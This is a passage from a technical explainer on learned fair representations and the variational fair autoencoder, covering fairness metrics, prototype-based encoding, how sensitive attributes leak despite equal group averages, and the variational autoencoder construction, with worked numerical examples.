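# Learned Fair Representations and the Variational Fair Autoencoder as Baselines for Removing Sensitive Attributes

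## Removing a sensitive attribute from data: the problem and how success is measured

Learned fair representations (LFR) and the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) are machine-learning methods that re-encode data about people. The new encoding should still let a computer predict some outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, but not a sensitive attribute such as gender, age or race. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced LFR, and *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) introduced VFAE. Researchers now use both as baselines, which are older methods they compare new ones against. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still includes LFR in its comparisons.

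Deleting the gender column from a lender's data generally doesn't keep gender out of its decisions, because other columns carry much of the same information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this problem redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. One old form of it is redlining, in which a lender refuses or limits services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. They also cite a study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer would hide little. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) describe Amazon's experimental hiring software, which reportedly marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's", something it could do without a gender column.

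### The trusted party and the vendor

The alternative is to change the data before anyone builds a classifier on it. An encoder turns a person's original features, X, into a new set of numbers, Z, called the representation. Zemel and colleagues wanted Z to lose whatever identifies the sensitive attribute, S, and to keep as much of the rest as possible, including what helps to predict the task label, Y. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) calls these two aims effectiveness and harmlessness. They conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people whose true label is positive, and parity then reduces accuracy.

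The usual reason for learning a fair representation, rather than training a fair classifier directly, is that the people who make the decisions may not be the people one trusts to be fair. Dwork and colleagues had in mind a real case in which an advertising network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and the bank Capital One used the segments to choose which credit card to show. In their scheme, a trusted data owner encodes the data, and a vendor who need not be trusted acts on the result. Zemel and colleagues kept this arrangement for LFR. An impartial party builds the encoder, and the vendor may then train any classifier on Z. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) adds a third role. For example, a credit bureau might prepare the data, a bank might use it, and a government authority might check it.

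Pitassi and Zemel's (2019) lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification*, distinguish an indifferent vendor, who cares only about profit or accuracy, from a malicious one, who sets out to discriminate and will give up accuracy to do it. A good encoding should prevent unfair treatment by either. This standard is demanding because the trusted party is responsible for classifiers it has never seen. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn that a downstream user may recover the attribute with a model more powerful than the one that hid it.

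### Fairness through awareness

LFR grew directly out of the paper by Dwork and colleagues, and Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel worked on both. The earlier paper starts from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It supposes a metric $d(x, x')$ that gives, for any two people, how far apart they are for the task at hand, with 0 meaning alike and 1 meaning quite different. The encoder $M$ is randomised: it assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The fairness condition, known as a Lipschitz condition, is

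$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair of people,}$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. If the outcomes are "loan" and "no loan" and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Among all the mappings that satisfy the condition, a linear program then finds the one with the lowest expected loss to the vendor.

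Zemel and colleagues saw two gaps in Dwork and colleagues' framework. First, someone has to supply the distance metric. Dwork and colleagues themselves regarded justifying its availability as one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and Chouldechova and Roth observe that defining such a metric would itself seem to require solving a hard problem in fairness. Second, the linear program produces a mapping for a fixed list of people and gives no procedure for new applicants. LFR learns a restricted form of the metric from data, and its encoder applies to anyone whose features are known.

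Group fairness is a different requirement. Its most common form, statistical parity, requires that the groups defined by S receive positive decisions at equal rates. It needs no metric and is easy to check, but Dwork and colleagues show that it guarantees individuals little. A firm can interview minority candidates at the required rate but choose unqualified ones, then use their failure to justify future discrimination. An advertiser can reach both groups equally often but select people who want the product from one group and people who don't from the other.

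Individual fairness does not guarantee parity either. Suppose nearly all of a small protected group falls in a cluster of people with low credit scores, while most other people fall in a cluster with high scores. Treating similar people similarly then gives the two groups different loan offers on average. Requiring parity as well means treating the two clusters nearly the same, which leaves only trivial rules, such as showing everyone the same advertisement. LFR is designed for both kinds of fairness, so it has to compromise between them.

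### The measures

Zemel and colleagues defined the scores that most later work reuses. Write $y_n$ for person n's true label (0 or 1), $\hat y_n$ for the prediction, and $N$ for the number of people. Accuracy is

$$\text{yAcc} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |y_n - \hat y_n|.$$

When the predictions are plain yes-or-no decisions, this is the share that are right. The discrimination score compares the average prediction in the two groups, of sizes $N_1$ and $N_0$:

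$$\text{yDiscrim} = \left|\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n:\,s_n=1}\hat y_n \;-\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{n:\,s_n=0}\hat y_n\right|.$$

The discrimination score is the difference in approval rates between two groups. A bank that approves 30% of men and 20% of women scores 0.10, and a score of zero means statistical parity. Louizos and colleagues compute the score both from decisions and from predicted probabilities, and the two results can differ. Zemel and colleagues also subtract discrimination from accuracy and use the result, Delta, to choose among a model's settings. Choosing this way treats a point of discrimination as exactly as bad as a point of lost accuracy, which is a value judgement.

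Consistency stands in for individual fairness. It compares each person's prediction with the mean prediction for the k people whose features are most similar:

$$\text{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat y_n - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in k\text{NN}(x_n)}\hat y_j\right|.$$

The formula in the 2013 paper sums the neighbours' predictions where it should average them. Taken literally, it would give a bank that approves everyone a score of 1/k instead of 1. The measure's usefulness also depends on how it defines neighbours. It uses closeness in the recorded columns, which is far from the agreed, task-specific similarity that Dwork and colleagues had in mind, and a column that acts as a proxy for race counts towards closeness like any other.

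These scores all concern decisions. To examine the representation itself, one trains a probe, a classifier that tries to predict S from Z after the encoder is finished. Its accuracy has the same form as before:

$$\text{sAcc} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|s_n - \hat s_n|.$$

A lower probe accuracy is better, down to the floor set by guessing without Z. Zemel and colleagues took this floor to be 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, which is right only when the groups are the same size. In the version of the Adult income data that *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes, 32.7% of the people are women, so a probe that always predicts "man" is right 67.3% of the time without using Z. This majority-class rate is the proper floor for plain accuracy, and Cerrato and colleagues judge their probes against it.

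Even then, a probe whose accuracy is at the floor does not prove that Z contains no information about the sensitive attribute. An encoding could split the Adult population into two equal halves, one 45% women and the other about 20%. "Man" would still be the best guess for everyone, so accuracy would stay at 67.3% even though the encoding reveals something about gender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women and the share of men that the probe classifies correctly. By this measure, a probe that answers "woman" for the first half and "man" for the second scores about 64%, against a floor of 50%. *FairSplit* (2026) uses balanced accuracy for this or a similar reason. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, for which chance is 0.5.

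The choice of probe matters as much as the choice of score, because a weak probe's failure to find the attribute is only weak evidence that it has been removed. Louizos and colleagues used two probes: logistic regression, which can only use a linear combination of the components of Z, and a random forest, which can pick out irregular regions. *FairSplit* gives a recent example of the difference. A non-linear probe recovered the attribute from the encoding in every setting, while a linear probe predicted it less accurately.

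### Fair decisions and invariant representations

Saying that a method "removes" gender can mean two different things. It can mean that decisions are fair, in the sense that a particular classifier trained on Z has a discrimination score near zero. It can also mean that the representation Z is invariant, with the same distribution in every group, so no probe can learn S from it. Cerrato and colleagues call these two frames of evaluation fair allocation and invariant representations.

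Invariance implies fair decisions. A vendor who sees only Z approves people at the rate

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = s) = \sum_z P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Z = z)\,P(Z = z \mid S = s),$$

and if the last factor is the same for every s, so is the approval rate, whatever the vendor does. The converse fails. Louizos and colleagues sketched the reason in a criticism of LFR: one group's codes might always be 0 or 1 while the other's lie in between, so that the averages match and the attribute leaks all the same. Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Let the encoding be a single number, which a bank reads as the probability of repayment, and take 100 men and 100 women.

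| People | Code | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 | Decision at a cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 50 men | 1 | approve | approve |
| 50 women | 0.3 | refuse | refuse |
| 50 women | 0.7 | approve | refuse |

The average code is 0.5 for both men and women, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank approves half of each group, so both versions of the discrimination score are zero. But the codes still reveal every person's gender, because men have codes of 0 or 1 and women have codes of 0.3 or 0.7. A decision tree with two cuts classifies all 200 people correctly, against a majority-class rate of 50%. Logistic regression fits a flat line because the two groups have the same average code, so it does no better than chance, and an auditor who ran only that probe would pass the encoding.

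The leak matters even when the vendor has no ill will. If a more cautious bank moves its cut-off to 0.8, it approves 50 men and no women, and the discrimination score rises from 0 to 0.5. To guard against such accidents, Cerrato and colleagues compute discrimination at 100 cut-offs and take the area under the resulting curve, which is about 0.3 here. A malicious vendor could do more harm by refusing everyone whose code is 0.3 or 0.7.

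Cerrato and colleagues point out that a classifier can also make fair decisions because it predicts Y badly. If S and Y are correlated, such a classifier will tend to treat the groups alike, because it has not learned the pattern that separates them. McNamara and colleagues see a perverse incentive in this, since a vendor who cares only about accuracy might audit the data with a weak learner to make the encoding appear fair, then deploy a stronger one.

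Invariance is the one of the two goals that justifies learning a representation. Someone who controls the final classifier and wants only fair decisions has simpler tools, such as adjusting the classifier's outputs separately for each group. Cerrato and colleagues describe this adjustment as provably optimal where the law allows the use of S at that stage. A representation has the further benefit that it can be given to a third party, but this benefit is small if the third party can infer S from it.

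### The three datasets

The original LFR and VFAE papers test their methods on the same three datasets, which later researchers have continued to use.

The Adult dataset describes 45,222 people from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, with 14 attributes each. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found it to be the most popular dataset in fairness research, with 118 uses in the articles they surveyed. They criticize it because predicting income from such features has little social use, the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary and rather high for 1994, and accuracy and fairness scores are both very sensitive to the choice of threshold.

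German credit is much smaller. It describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes and classes each customer as a good or a bad credit risk. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. Everyone in the data had already received a loan, and the compilers included extra bad debts to even out the classes. Marital status and sex share a single column, and one of its values covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Fabris and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can recover sex from the file, and that experiments which claim to do so are "noisy at best". Even so, researchers still use the dataset, and *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) takes gender as the sensitive attribute for both German credit and Adult. Zemel and colleagues hid age in German credit and gender in Adult, though Louizos and colleagues describe gender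 as the sensitive attribute in German credit and age as the one in Adult.

Heritage Health, the largest of the datasets, comes from a prize competition and covers 147,473 patients. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the sensitive attribute is age, which Zemel and colleagues split at 65. They used 1,157 features per patient, while Pitassi and Zemel's slides list 139 for the same number of patients, so readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone which features went into the encoder. Only about 15% of the patients went into hospital, so a classifier that has learned nothing and answers "no" for everyone is about 85% accurate, with a discrimination score of 0 and a consistency of 1.

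## How learned fair representations (LFR) work

LFR is a form of clustering. It places K reference points, called prototypes, in the same space as the data and describes each person by the probability of belonging to each prototype. A prototype has a value in every column, so it looks like the record of an imaginary person, except that it can have fractional values in yes-or-no columns, such as 0.4 for "married". Training moves the prototypes until the two groups have the same average probability of belonging to each one.

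Pitassi and Zemel describe an initial formulation in which a classifier predicts Y from Z, an adversary tries to predict S from Z, and the encoder is trained to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. Training them in alternation was unstable. Using clusters, which limit Z to K possible values, made the problem tractable because hiding the group then only requires matching K proportions across groups.

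### From a record to K probabilities

Let $x_n$ be the record of person n, with D columns, and let $v_k$ be prototype k. The distance between them is a weighted sum of squared differences,

$$d(x_n, v_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i\,(x_{ni} - v_{ki})^2,$$

where the feature weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much column i counts. The probability that person n belongs to prototype k is

$$M_{nk} = P(Z = k \mid x_n) = \frac{\exp(-d(x_n, v_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-d(x_n, v_j))}.$$

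The softmax function turns a list of distances into K positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest number going to the nearest prototype. Ren and MacKay (2019), in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*, compare the result to k-means, a standard clustering method, though k-means puts each point in only one cluster.

Suppose a university records two marks for each applicant, economics and sport, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model has two prototypes, a strong student at (0.9, 0.8) and a weak one at (0.2, 0.3), and both feature weights are 10. An applicant with marks of (0.7, 0.4) is at distance 2.0 from the strong prototype and 2.6 from the weak one, so her new representation is the pair of probabilities 0.65 and 0.35.

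The feature weights also control how strongly the assignment probabilities favor one prototype over another. The same applicant's probabilities would be almost even if both weights were 1, but the strong prototype's probability would rise above 0.99 if both were 100.

### The three-part loss

LFR learns by minimising a single quantity,

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,$$

in which the constants $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$ set the importance of parity, reconstruction and prediction. The parity term compares the average probabilities of the two groups, prototype by prototype:

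$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\bar M_k^{(1)} - \bar M_k^{(0)}\right|, \qquad \bar M_k^{(s)} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{n:\,s_n = s} M_{nk}.$$

The fairness term is 0 when the two groups' averages are equal for every prototype and 2 when the groups have no prototype in common. If women average (0.6, 0.4) and men average (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.2. The term applies to the encoding, not to the decisions, because the trusted party who builds the encoder doesn't know what the vendor will decide.

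Parity is easy to achieve with a useless encoding. If all the prototypes sit at the same point, everyone is assigned to each one with probability 1/K, so $L_z$ is zero but the encoding contains no information about the input. LFR needs the other two terms in its loss to rule out this trivial solution. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out the same problem for their own adversarial method in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*.

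The reconstruction term measures how well one can rebuild a person's record from the K probabilities:

$$L_x = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert x_n - \hat x_n\rVert^2, \qquad \hat x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk}\,v_k.$$

For the applicant above, the rebuilt record is (0.65, 0.62). The first value is close to her economics mark of 0.7, but the second is well above her sport mark of 0.4. Records are rebuilt to keep information that a vendor might want for another task. The formula treats proxies for S like any other column, so an encoder that rebuilds them well tends to do worse on parity.

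Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) treat reconstruction as LFR's proxy for individual fairness, though a loose one, since $L_x$ includes no comparison between people. Their own method, iFair, keeps the prototypes and the softmax but replaces the parity term with a penalty on any change that encoding makes to the distance between two people. They measure the original distance without the sensitive columns.

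The prediction term gives each prototype a score $w_k$ between 0 and 1, which acts as its own probability of a positive label. A person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities:

$$\hat y_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk}\,w_k, \qquad L_y = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n\log\hat y_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-\hat y_n)\big].$$

If the strong prototype has a score of 0.9 and the weak one has a score of 0.1, the prediction for the applicant is 0.62. This adds 0.48 to the loss if she succeeds and 0.96 if she doesn't.

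Zemel and colleagues minimise L with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, which adjusts the prototypes, the scores and the feature weights together. They fix $A_x$ at 0.01 and try values between 0.1 and 10 for the other two constants, along with $A_z = 0$, which removes the parity term. The constants don't directly show how much accuracy is traded for fairness, because $L_x$ and $L_y$, as written, are sums over everyone in the data and grow with its size, while $L_z$ never exceeds 2. Ren and MacKay average the sums over people instead and divide the parity term by K, so the same constants would weight the terms differently in their version. Zemel and colleagues also tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes in their supplementary material, and larger numbers gave better accuracy and worse fairness.

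### Feature weights that differ by group

In the full model, each group has its own feature weights, $\alpha^+$ for the protected group and $\alpha^-$ for everyone else. The reason comes from an example by Dwork and colleagues, in which one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while another does the reverse. An organisation that looks for economists in both cultures will pick the wrong people from one of them, even if it takes equal shares of both. Zemel and colleagues call this the inversion problem. In their version, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, and excellence in sport predicts it in another.

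Separate weights let the encoder account for the difference. Suppose the prototypes stay the same and the applicant still has marks of (0.7, 0.4). If her community's weights are 10 for economics and 2 for sport, her probability for the strong prototype rises to 0.86. If they are 2 for economics and 10 for sport, it falls to 0.25.

On the Adult data, the feature weights for women and men differed most on the never-married column, which had more weight in the encoding of women. Zemel and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can adapt to inverted cases. This is weak evidence, because training sets the feature weights to reduce the whole loss, including the parity term, and a large difference between the groups may only be a way to bring their averages closer together.

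The encoder uses separate distance weights, $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$, for the two groups, so it cannot encode a new applicant without knowing the applicant's group. The trusted party must therefore collect the sensitive attribute from everyone who applies, as well as from the people in the training data. Zemel and colleagues assume that the system has access to this attribute.

They also weaken individual fairness. Within a group, people with nearly identical records get nearly identical probabilities, because the same smooth formula applies to all of them. But two people from different groups can have identical records and quite different codes, as the example shows. Dwork and colleagues had already made a similar concession to get parity between groups that differ greatly in their qualifications. They kept the requirement of similar treatment for pairs within a group and relaxed it for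 pairs from different groups.

Lahoti and colleagues used 100 synthetic data points, each with two features and a group label, to show how much group membership affects LFR's representation. They assigned the labels in three ways, once at random and twice according to one of the features, and left everything else unchanged. LFR's representation changed markedly between assignments, while iFair's hardly changed. Some of the change would occur even if LFR used one set of weights for everybody, because the parity term depends on group membership.

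The version in Pitassi and Zemel's slides computes each probability from a weighted sum of the person's columns, with separate weights for each group and each cluster, and omits the reconstruction term. It too needs S for every new person.

### Why equal averages give equal average predictions

The parity term says nothing about decisions, so LFR needs an argument that connects them. Suppose training has brought $L_z$ to zero. The average prediction in group 1 is then

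$$\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n:\,s_n=1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk}w_k \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar M_k^{(1)} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar M_k^{(0)} \;=\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{n:\,s_n=0}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk}w_k,$$

which is the average prediction in group 0. The first equality swaps the order of the two sums, the middle one uses $L_z = 0$, and the last one swaps the sums back.

Parity is never exact in practice, but the two groups' average predictions can differ by at most $L_z/2$. This bound holds because the K differences between the groups' prototype averages add up to zero and every score lies between 0 and 1. If women average (0.6, 0.4) and men (0.5, 0.5), the gap is at most 0.1, whatever scores the vendor gives the two prototypes.

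The proof works only if the prediction is linear, meaning that it multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results. Otherwise one can't swap the sums. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that the property follows from their linear approach, but they also present the representation as able to make any classification algorithm fair. The proof doesn't support that, even for logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through a curve that flattens at both ends.

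The guarantee also does not cover decisions made with a cut-off. A university that admitted each applicant with probability $\hat y_n$ would admit the two groups at equal rates, apart from chance, but one that admitted everyone with $\hat y_n$ above 0.6 might not.

### The leak

Louizos and colleagues objected that groups can have different codes even when their averages are equal, and this objection applies directly to $L_z$. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and two groups of equal size.

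| People | Probabilities | Prediction | Cut-off at 0.4 | Cut-off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group 0 | (1, 0) | 0.9 | accept | accept |
| Half of group 0 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | refuse | refuse |
| All of group 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | accept | refuse |

Both groups have average probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), so $L_z$ is zero, and both have an average prediction of 0.5, as the proof requires. But anyone who sees a person's two probabilities knows the person's group. The vendor accepts half of group 0 and nobody from group 1 with a cut-off of 0.6, but half of group 0 and all of group 1 with a cut-off of 0.4. The discrimination score, computed from decisions, is 0.5 both times, but the disadvantaged group changes.

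Logistic regression can make even the groups' average predictions differ. If a vendor computes the log-odds of success by multiplying the first probability by six and subtracting four, the two halves of group 0 get predictions of 0.88 and 0.02, which average 0.45, while everyone in group 1 gets 0.27.

The softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but it comes very close when the feature weights are large. Separate weights for each group make the pattern easy to produce. If group 1's weights are all zero, everyone in it is at distance zero from both prototypes and gets (0.5, 0.5) regardless of their record. If group 0's weights are large, its members are assigned almost entirely to one prototype or the other. The reconstruction and prediction terms discourage this extreme outcome because it discards all information about group 1's members. They don't prevent a milder one, in which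 one group's assignments are more decisive than the other's, and the parity term doesn't penalise either outcome.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally against comparing average predictions, and cites Zemel and colleagues as an example of the practice. In one of its toy cases, everyone in one group has a prediction of 0.5, while in the other group four people have 0.4 and one has 0.9. The averages are equal because of a single outlier. The paper also proves that the gap between average predictions is never larger than the average gap in acceptance rates across all cut-offs from 0 to 1. It can be much smaller. In the table above, the gap between average predictions is 0, while the average gap in acceptance rates is 0.4.

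The problem also occurs with real data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average predictions. The averages were almost the same after training, but the distributions were still visibly different. Although the network was not LFR, its penalty has the same weakness as LFR's.

*Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer and Epifanio, 2025) describes a method closely related to LFR that has the same limitation. It also represents each person as a mixture of K templates, which it calls archetypes. Alcacer and Epifanio first ask that no function of the mixture reveal the group, but conclude that this is too much to require of such a method. They instead require that no linear function of the mixture be correlated with the group. For two groups, this is equivalent to giving them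 the same average for every template, which is LFR's condition $L_z = 0$. They acknowledge that a strong enough adversary may still recover some information about the group.

The equivalence also limits what LFR's own test for leaks can detect. Zemel and colleagues train a probe that predicts S as a weighted sum of the K probabilities, $\hat s_n = \sum_k M_{nk}u_k$, where the $u_k$ are fitted numbers. This has the same form as the prediction of Y, so the same proof applies. When $L_z$ is zero, the probe's average output is the same in both groups, and if its outputs stay between 0 and 1, its accuracy, as the paper defines it, can't exceed the majority-class rate. A low score therefore mostly confirms that training has reduced $L_z$, and the probe can't detect the leak in the table.

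### A drawn prototype and a vector of probabilities

Zemel and colleagues make an argument that seems to cover every classifier. They say that if $L_z$ is small, learning that a person belongs to prototype k hardly changes the probability that the person is in the protected group, so the mutual information between Z and S is small. Pitassi and Zemel give the exact version, in which the mutual information is zero when $P(Z \mid S=1) = P(Z \mid S=0)$.

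This conclusion holds on average, but not for every individual. Suppose one in a thousand members of the protected group belongs to a rare prototype and nobody else does. The difference in averages for that prototype is only 0.001, but anyone who belongs to it is certainly in the protected group. The mutual information is still only about 0.0005 bits if the groups are equal in size, because so few people are affected.

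The larger difficulty is what Z refers to. In the argument, Z is a single prototype that the encoder draws at random for each person, using the probabilities $M_{n1}, \dots, M_{nK}$, and the argument is correct for such a draw. In the table above, a member of either group draws the strong prototype with probability one half, so no classifier, however powerful, can infer the group from the draw. A vendor who sees only the label k can only assign a number to each of the K labels, and any such rule is linear in the sense that the parity proof requires.

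The full vector of probabilities is a different object. In the same example, the drawn prototype contains 0 bits of information about the group and the vector contains 1 bit, which is all there is to know. Information theory gives an inequality between the two, but it points the wrong way for LFR. Since the draw depends on the person only through the vector $M_n$, we have

$$I(Z; S) \le I(M_n; S),$$

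so a small value on the left puts no limit on the right.

The same distinction affects how later results on fair representations apply to LFR. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) proves that low mutual information between a randomised representation and the group limits the parity gap of any classifier trained only on that representation. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) cites Zemel and colleagues, among others, for the rule that an invariant representation gives equal rates of positive decisions. Both results apply to LFR if the vendor receives one drawn prototype per person. If the vendor receives the vector, both results would require the vector to have the same distribution in both groups, but $L_z$ equalises only its mean.

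In their transfer experiment, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult records and trained LFR to predict income while hiding gender. They then gave each person's whole vector of K probabilities to a new linear predictor of age. Because this predictor was linear, the parity proof still covered its average output, but the mutual-information argument did not cover the vector. A random forest is not linear, and when Louizos and colleagues trained one on the vectors from their own LFR model of the Adult data, it detected the sensitive attribute. LFR's built-in predictions of Y also use the whole vector.

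Passing on only the drawn prototype would stop the leak, but one of ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits of information about a person, and two applicants with identical records may draw different labels and get different decisions. Dwork and colleagues accept this kind of randomness in their scheme, where the bank sees only the market segment that the encoder draws for each visitor. In the table above, drawing prototypes would make the acceptance rate one half in both groups at any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9. However, a coin toss would decide each person's outcome in group 1, while outcomes in group 0 would still depend on people's records.

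### The limits of prototypes

LFR rebuilds each person's record as a weighted average of the K prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. With two prototypes, every rebuilt record lies on the line segment between them. With ten, an encoding has nine degrees of freedom, however many columns the original record has. Lahoti and colleagues, whose method has the same design, attribute a small loss in their method's accuracy to information lost in learning the prototypes.

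Relying on prototypes may be tolerable for a small table, where a few typical customers can stand for most of the rest, but it suits images badly because a weighted average of ten photographs of faces is blurry. Louizos and colleagues tested their own method on pictures of 38 people lit from five directions. A model built on clusters would need something like a prototype for each of the 190 combinations. They prefer what they call a distributed representation, in which many numbers vary independently, so that some can describe the face and others the light. Edwards and Storkey similarly criticize LFR for learning "essentially categorical representations", and they used neural networks instead to remove text from photographs of faces.

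LFR also handles only one yes-or-no outcome and a single protected group specified in advance, so Lahoti and colleagues left it out of their experiments on ranking job candidates. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of the fairness toolkit AIF360 and could not find which types of dataset its version of LFR accepts.

Zemel and colleagues present prototypes as one of many possible forms of representation and name distributed representations as a direction for future work. Ren and MacKay call the prototype approach "very limiting" and explain that one can't swap in a richer encoder and leave the rest of the method unchanged, because the parity term makes sense only when Z takes a limited number of values. If Z is a list of continuous numbers, there are no K proportions to equalise, and one needs another way to measure how far apart the two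 groups' distributions are.

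## How the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) works

VFAE encodes each person as a list of continuous numbers (50 in most of the experiments by Louizos and colleagues) instead of as K cluster probabilities. Continuous codes appealed to Pitassi and Zemel partly because researchers already had powerful neural-network methods for learning them. VFAE builds on one of these methods, the variational autoencoder. Louizos and colleagues gave the autoencoder's decoder the sensitive attribute, used the task label to shape the code, and added a penalty for differences between the groups' codes.

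### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a record into a short code, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the record from the code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a version in which both steps are random.

The method assumes that every record $x$ is generated in two steps. First, a hidden code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every component). Then the record is drawn from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which the decoder computes. For a yes-or-no column such as "married", the decoder outputs a probability.

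Fitting the decoder means adjusting it until the real records are as probable as possible. But the probability of a record is an average over all the codes that might have produced it, and with a neural network as decoder this average has no workable formula. The encoder offers a way round. For each record it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every component of the code. Together they define a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, which is a guess at the codes that could have produced the record. Kingma and Welling then maximise the right-hand side of

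$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The right-hand side is a lower bound because the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between the encoder's approximate distribution of codes for that record and the true one, and a KL divergence is never negative.

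The first term of the bound is higher when the decoder reconstructs the input better. For a married person, the "married" column adds $\log 0.9$, or −0.11, if the decoder gave "married" a probability of 0.9, but −2.30 if the decoder gave it 0.1.

The second term penalizes information in the code. With a standard normal prior, each component adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2)$. A component with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for everybody is pure noise and adds no penalty. A component with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82. The encoder therefore does best to store only information that improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the penalty.

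During training, the computer draws a code as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. This keeps the randomness separate from $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per record was enough with batches of about 100.

### Giving the decoder the sensitive attribute

The simplest version of the method by Louizos and colleagues changes the story of how records arise. A record now has two independent sources, the sensitive attribute s and a code z for everything else:

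$$z \sim p(z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z, s).$$

The decoder receives $s$ along with the code. The encoder also receives $s$, so it becomes $q(z \mid x, s)$. The bound otherwise stays the same.

Because the decoder receives s directly, training favors a code that leaves s out. For example, the records might have a column with the values "husband", "wife" and "single". An ordinary autoencoder has to store which of the three applies in its code. If the decoder already has the person's gender, the code only needs to store "married" or "single", and the decoder can use gender to tell "husband" from "wife". Storing gender again would raise the divergence term without improving the reconstruction. LFR has no such mechanism, because it rebuilds records from the K probabilities alone.

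The pressure applies only to information that s makes redundant. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, the decoder can't determine occupation from gender alone. The code therefore still has to store occupation, which reveals something about gender.

### Adding the label

The model so far makes no use of the task label Y. Louizos and colleagues warn that this can do harm when S and Y are correlated, because an encoder that removes S may remove what predicts Y along with it. They therefore add a second layer to the story:

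$$y \sim p(y), \quad z_2 \sim p(z_2), \qquad z_1 \sim p(z_1 \mid z_2, y), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z_1, s).$$

The code $z_1$ is the representation Z that the trusted party passes on. It depends on the label y and on a second code, $z_2$, which captures differences between people with the same label. In lending, y would be repayment or default, and $z_2$ would cover the differences among people who repay.

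Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* to train classifiers when few records have labels. They trained the first layer, froze its codes and then trained the second layer on them. Louizos and colleagues train everything at once, so the label can influence $z_1$ while the encoder is still learning.

Three networks run in the encoding direction. One computes $q(z_1 \mid x, s)$, another computes $q(z_2 \mid z_1, y)$, and a logistic regression, $q(y \mid z_1)$, predicts the label from the code. For a person with a known label, the bound is

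$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z_1, s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z_1 \mid z_2, y) - \log q(z_1 \mid x, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_2 \mid z_1, y)\,\|\,p(z_2))\big],$$

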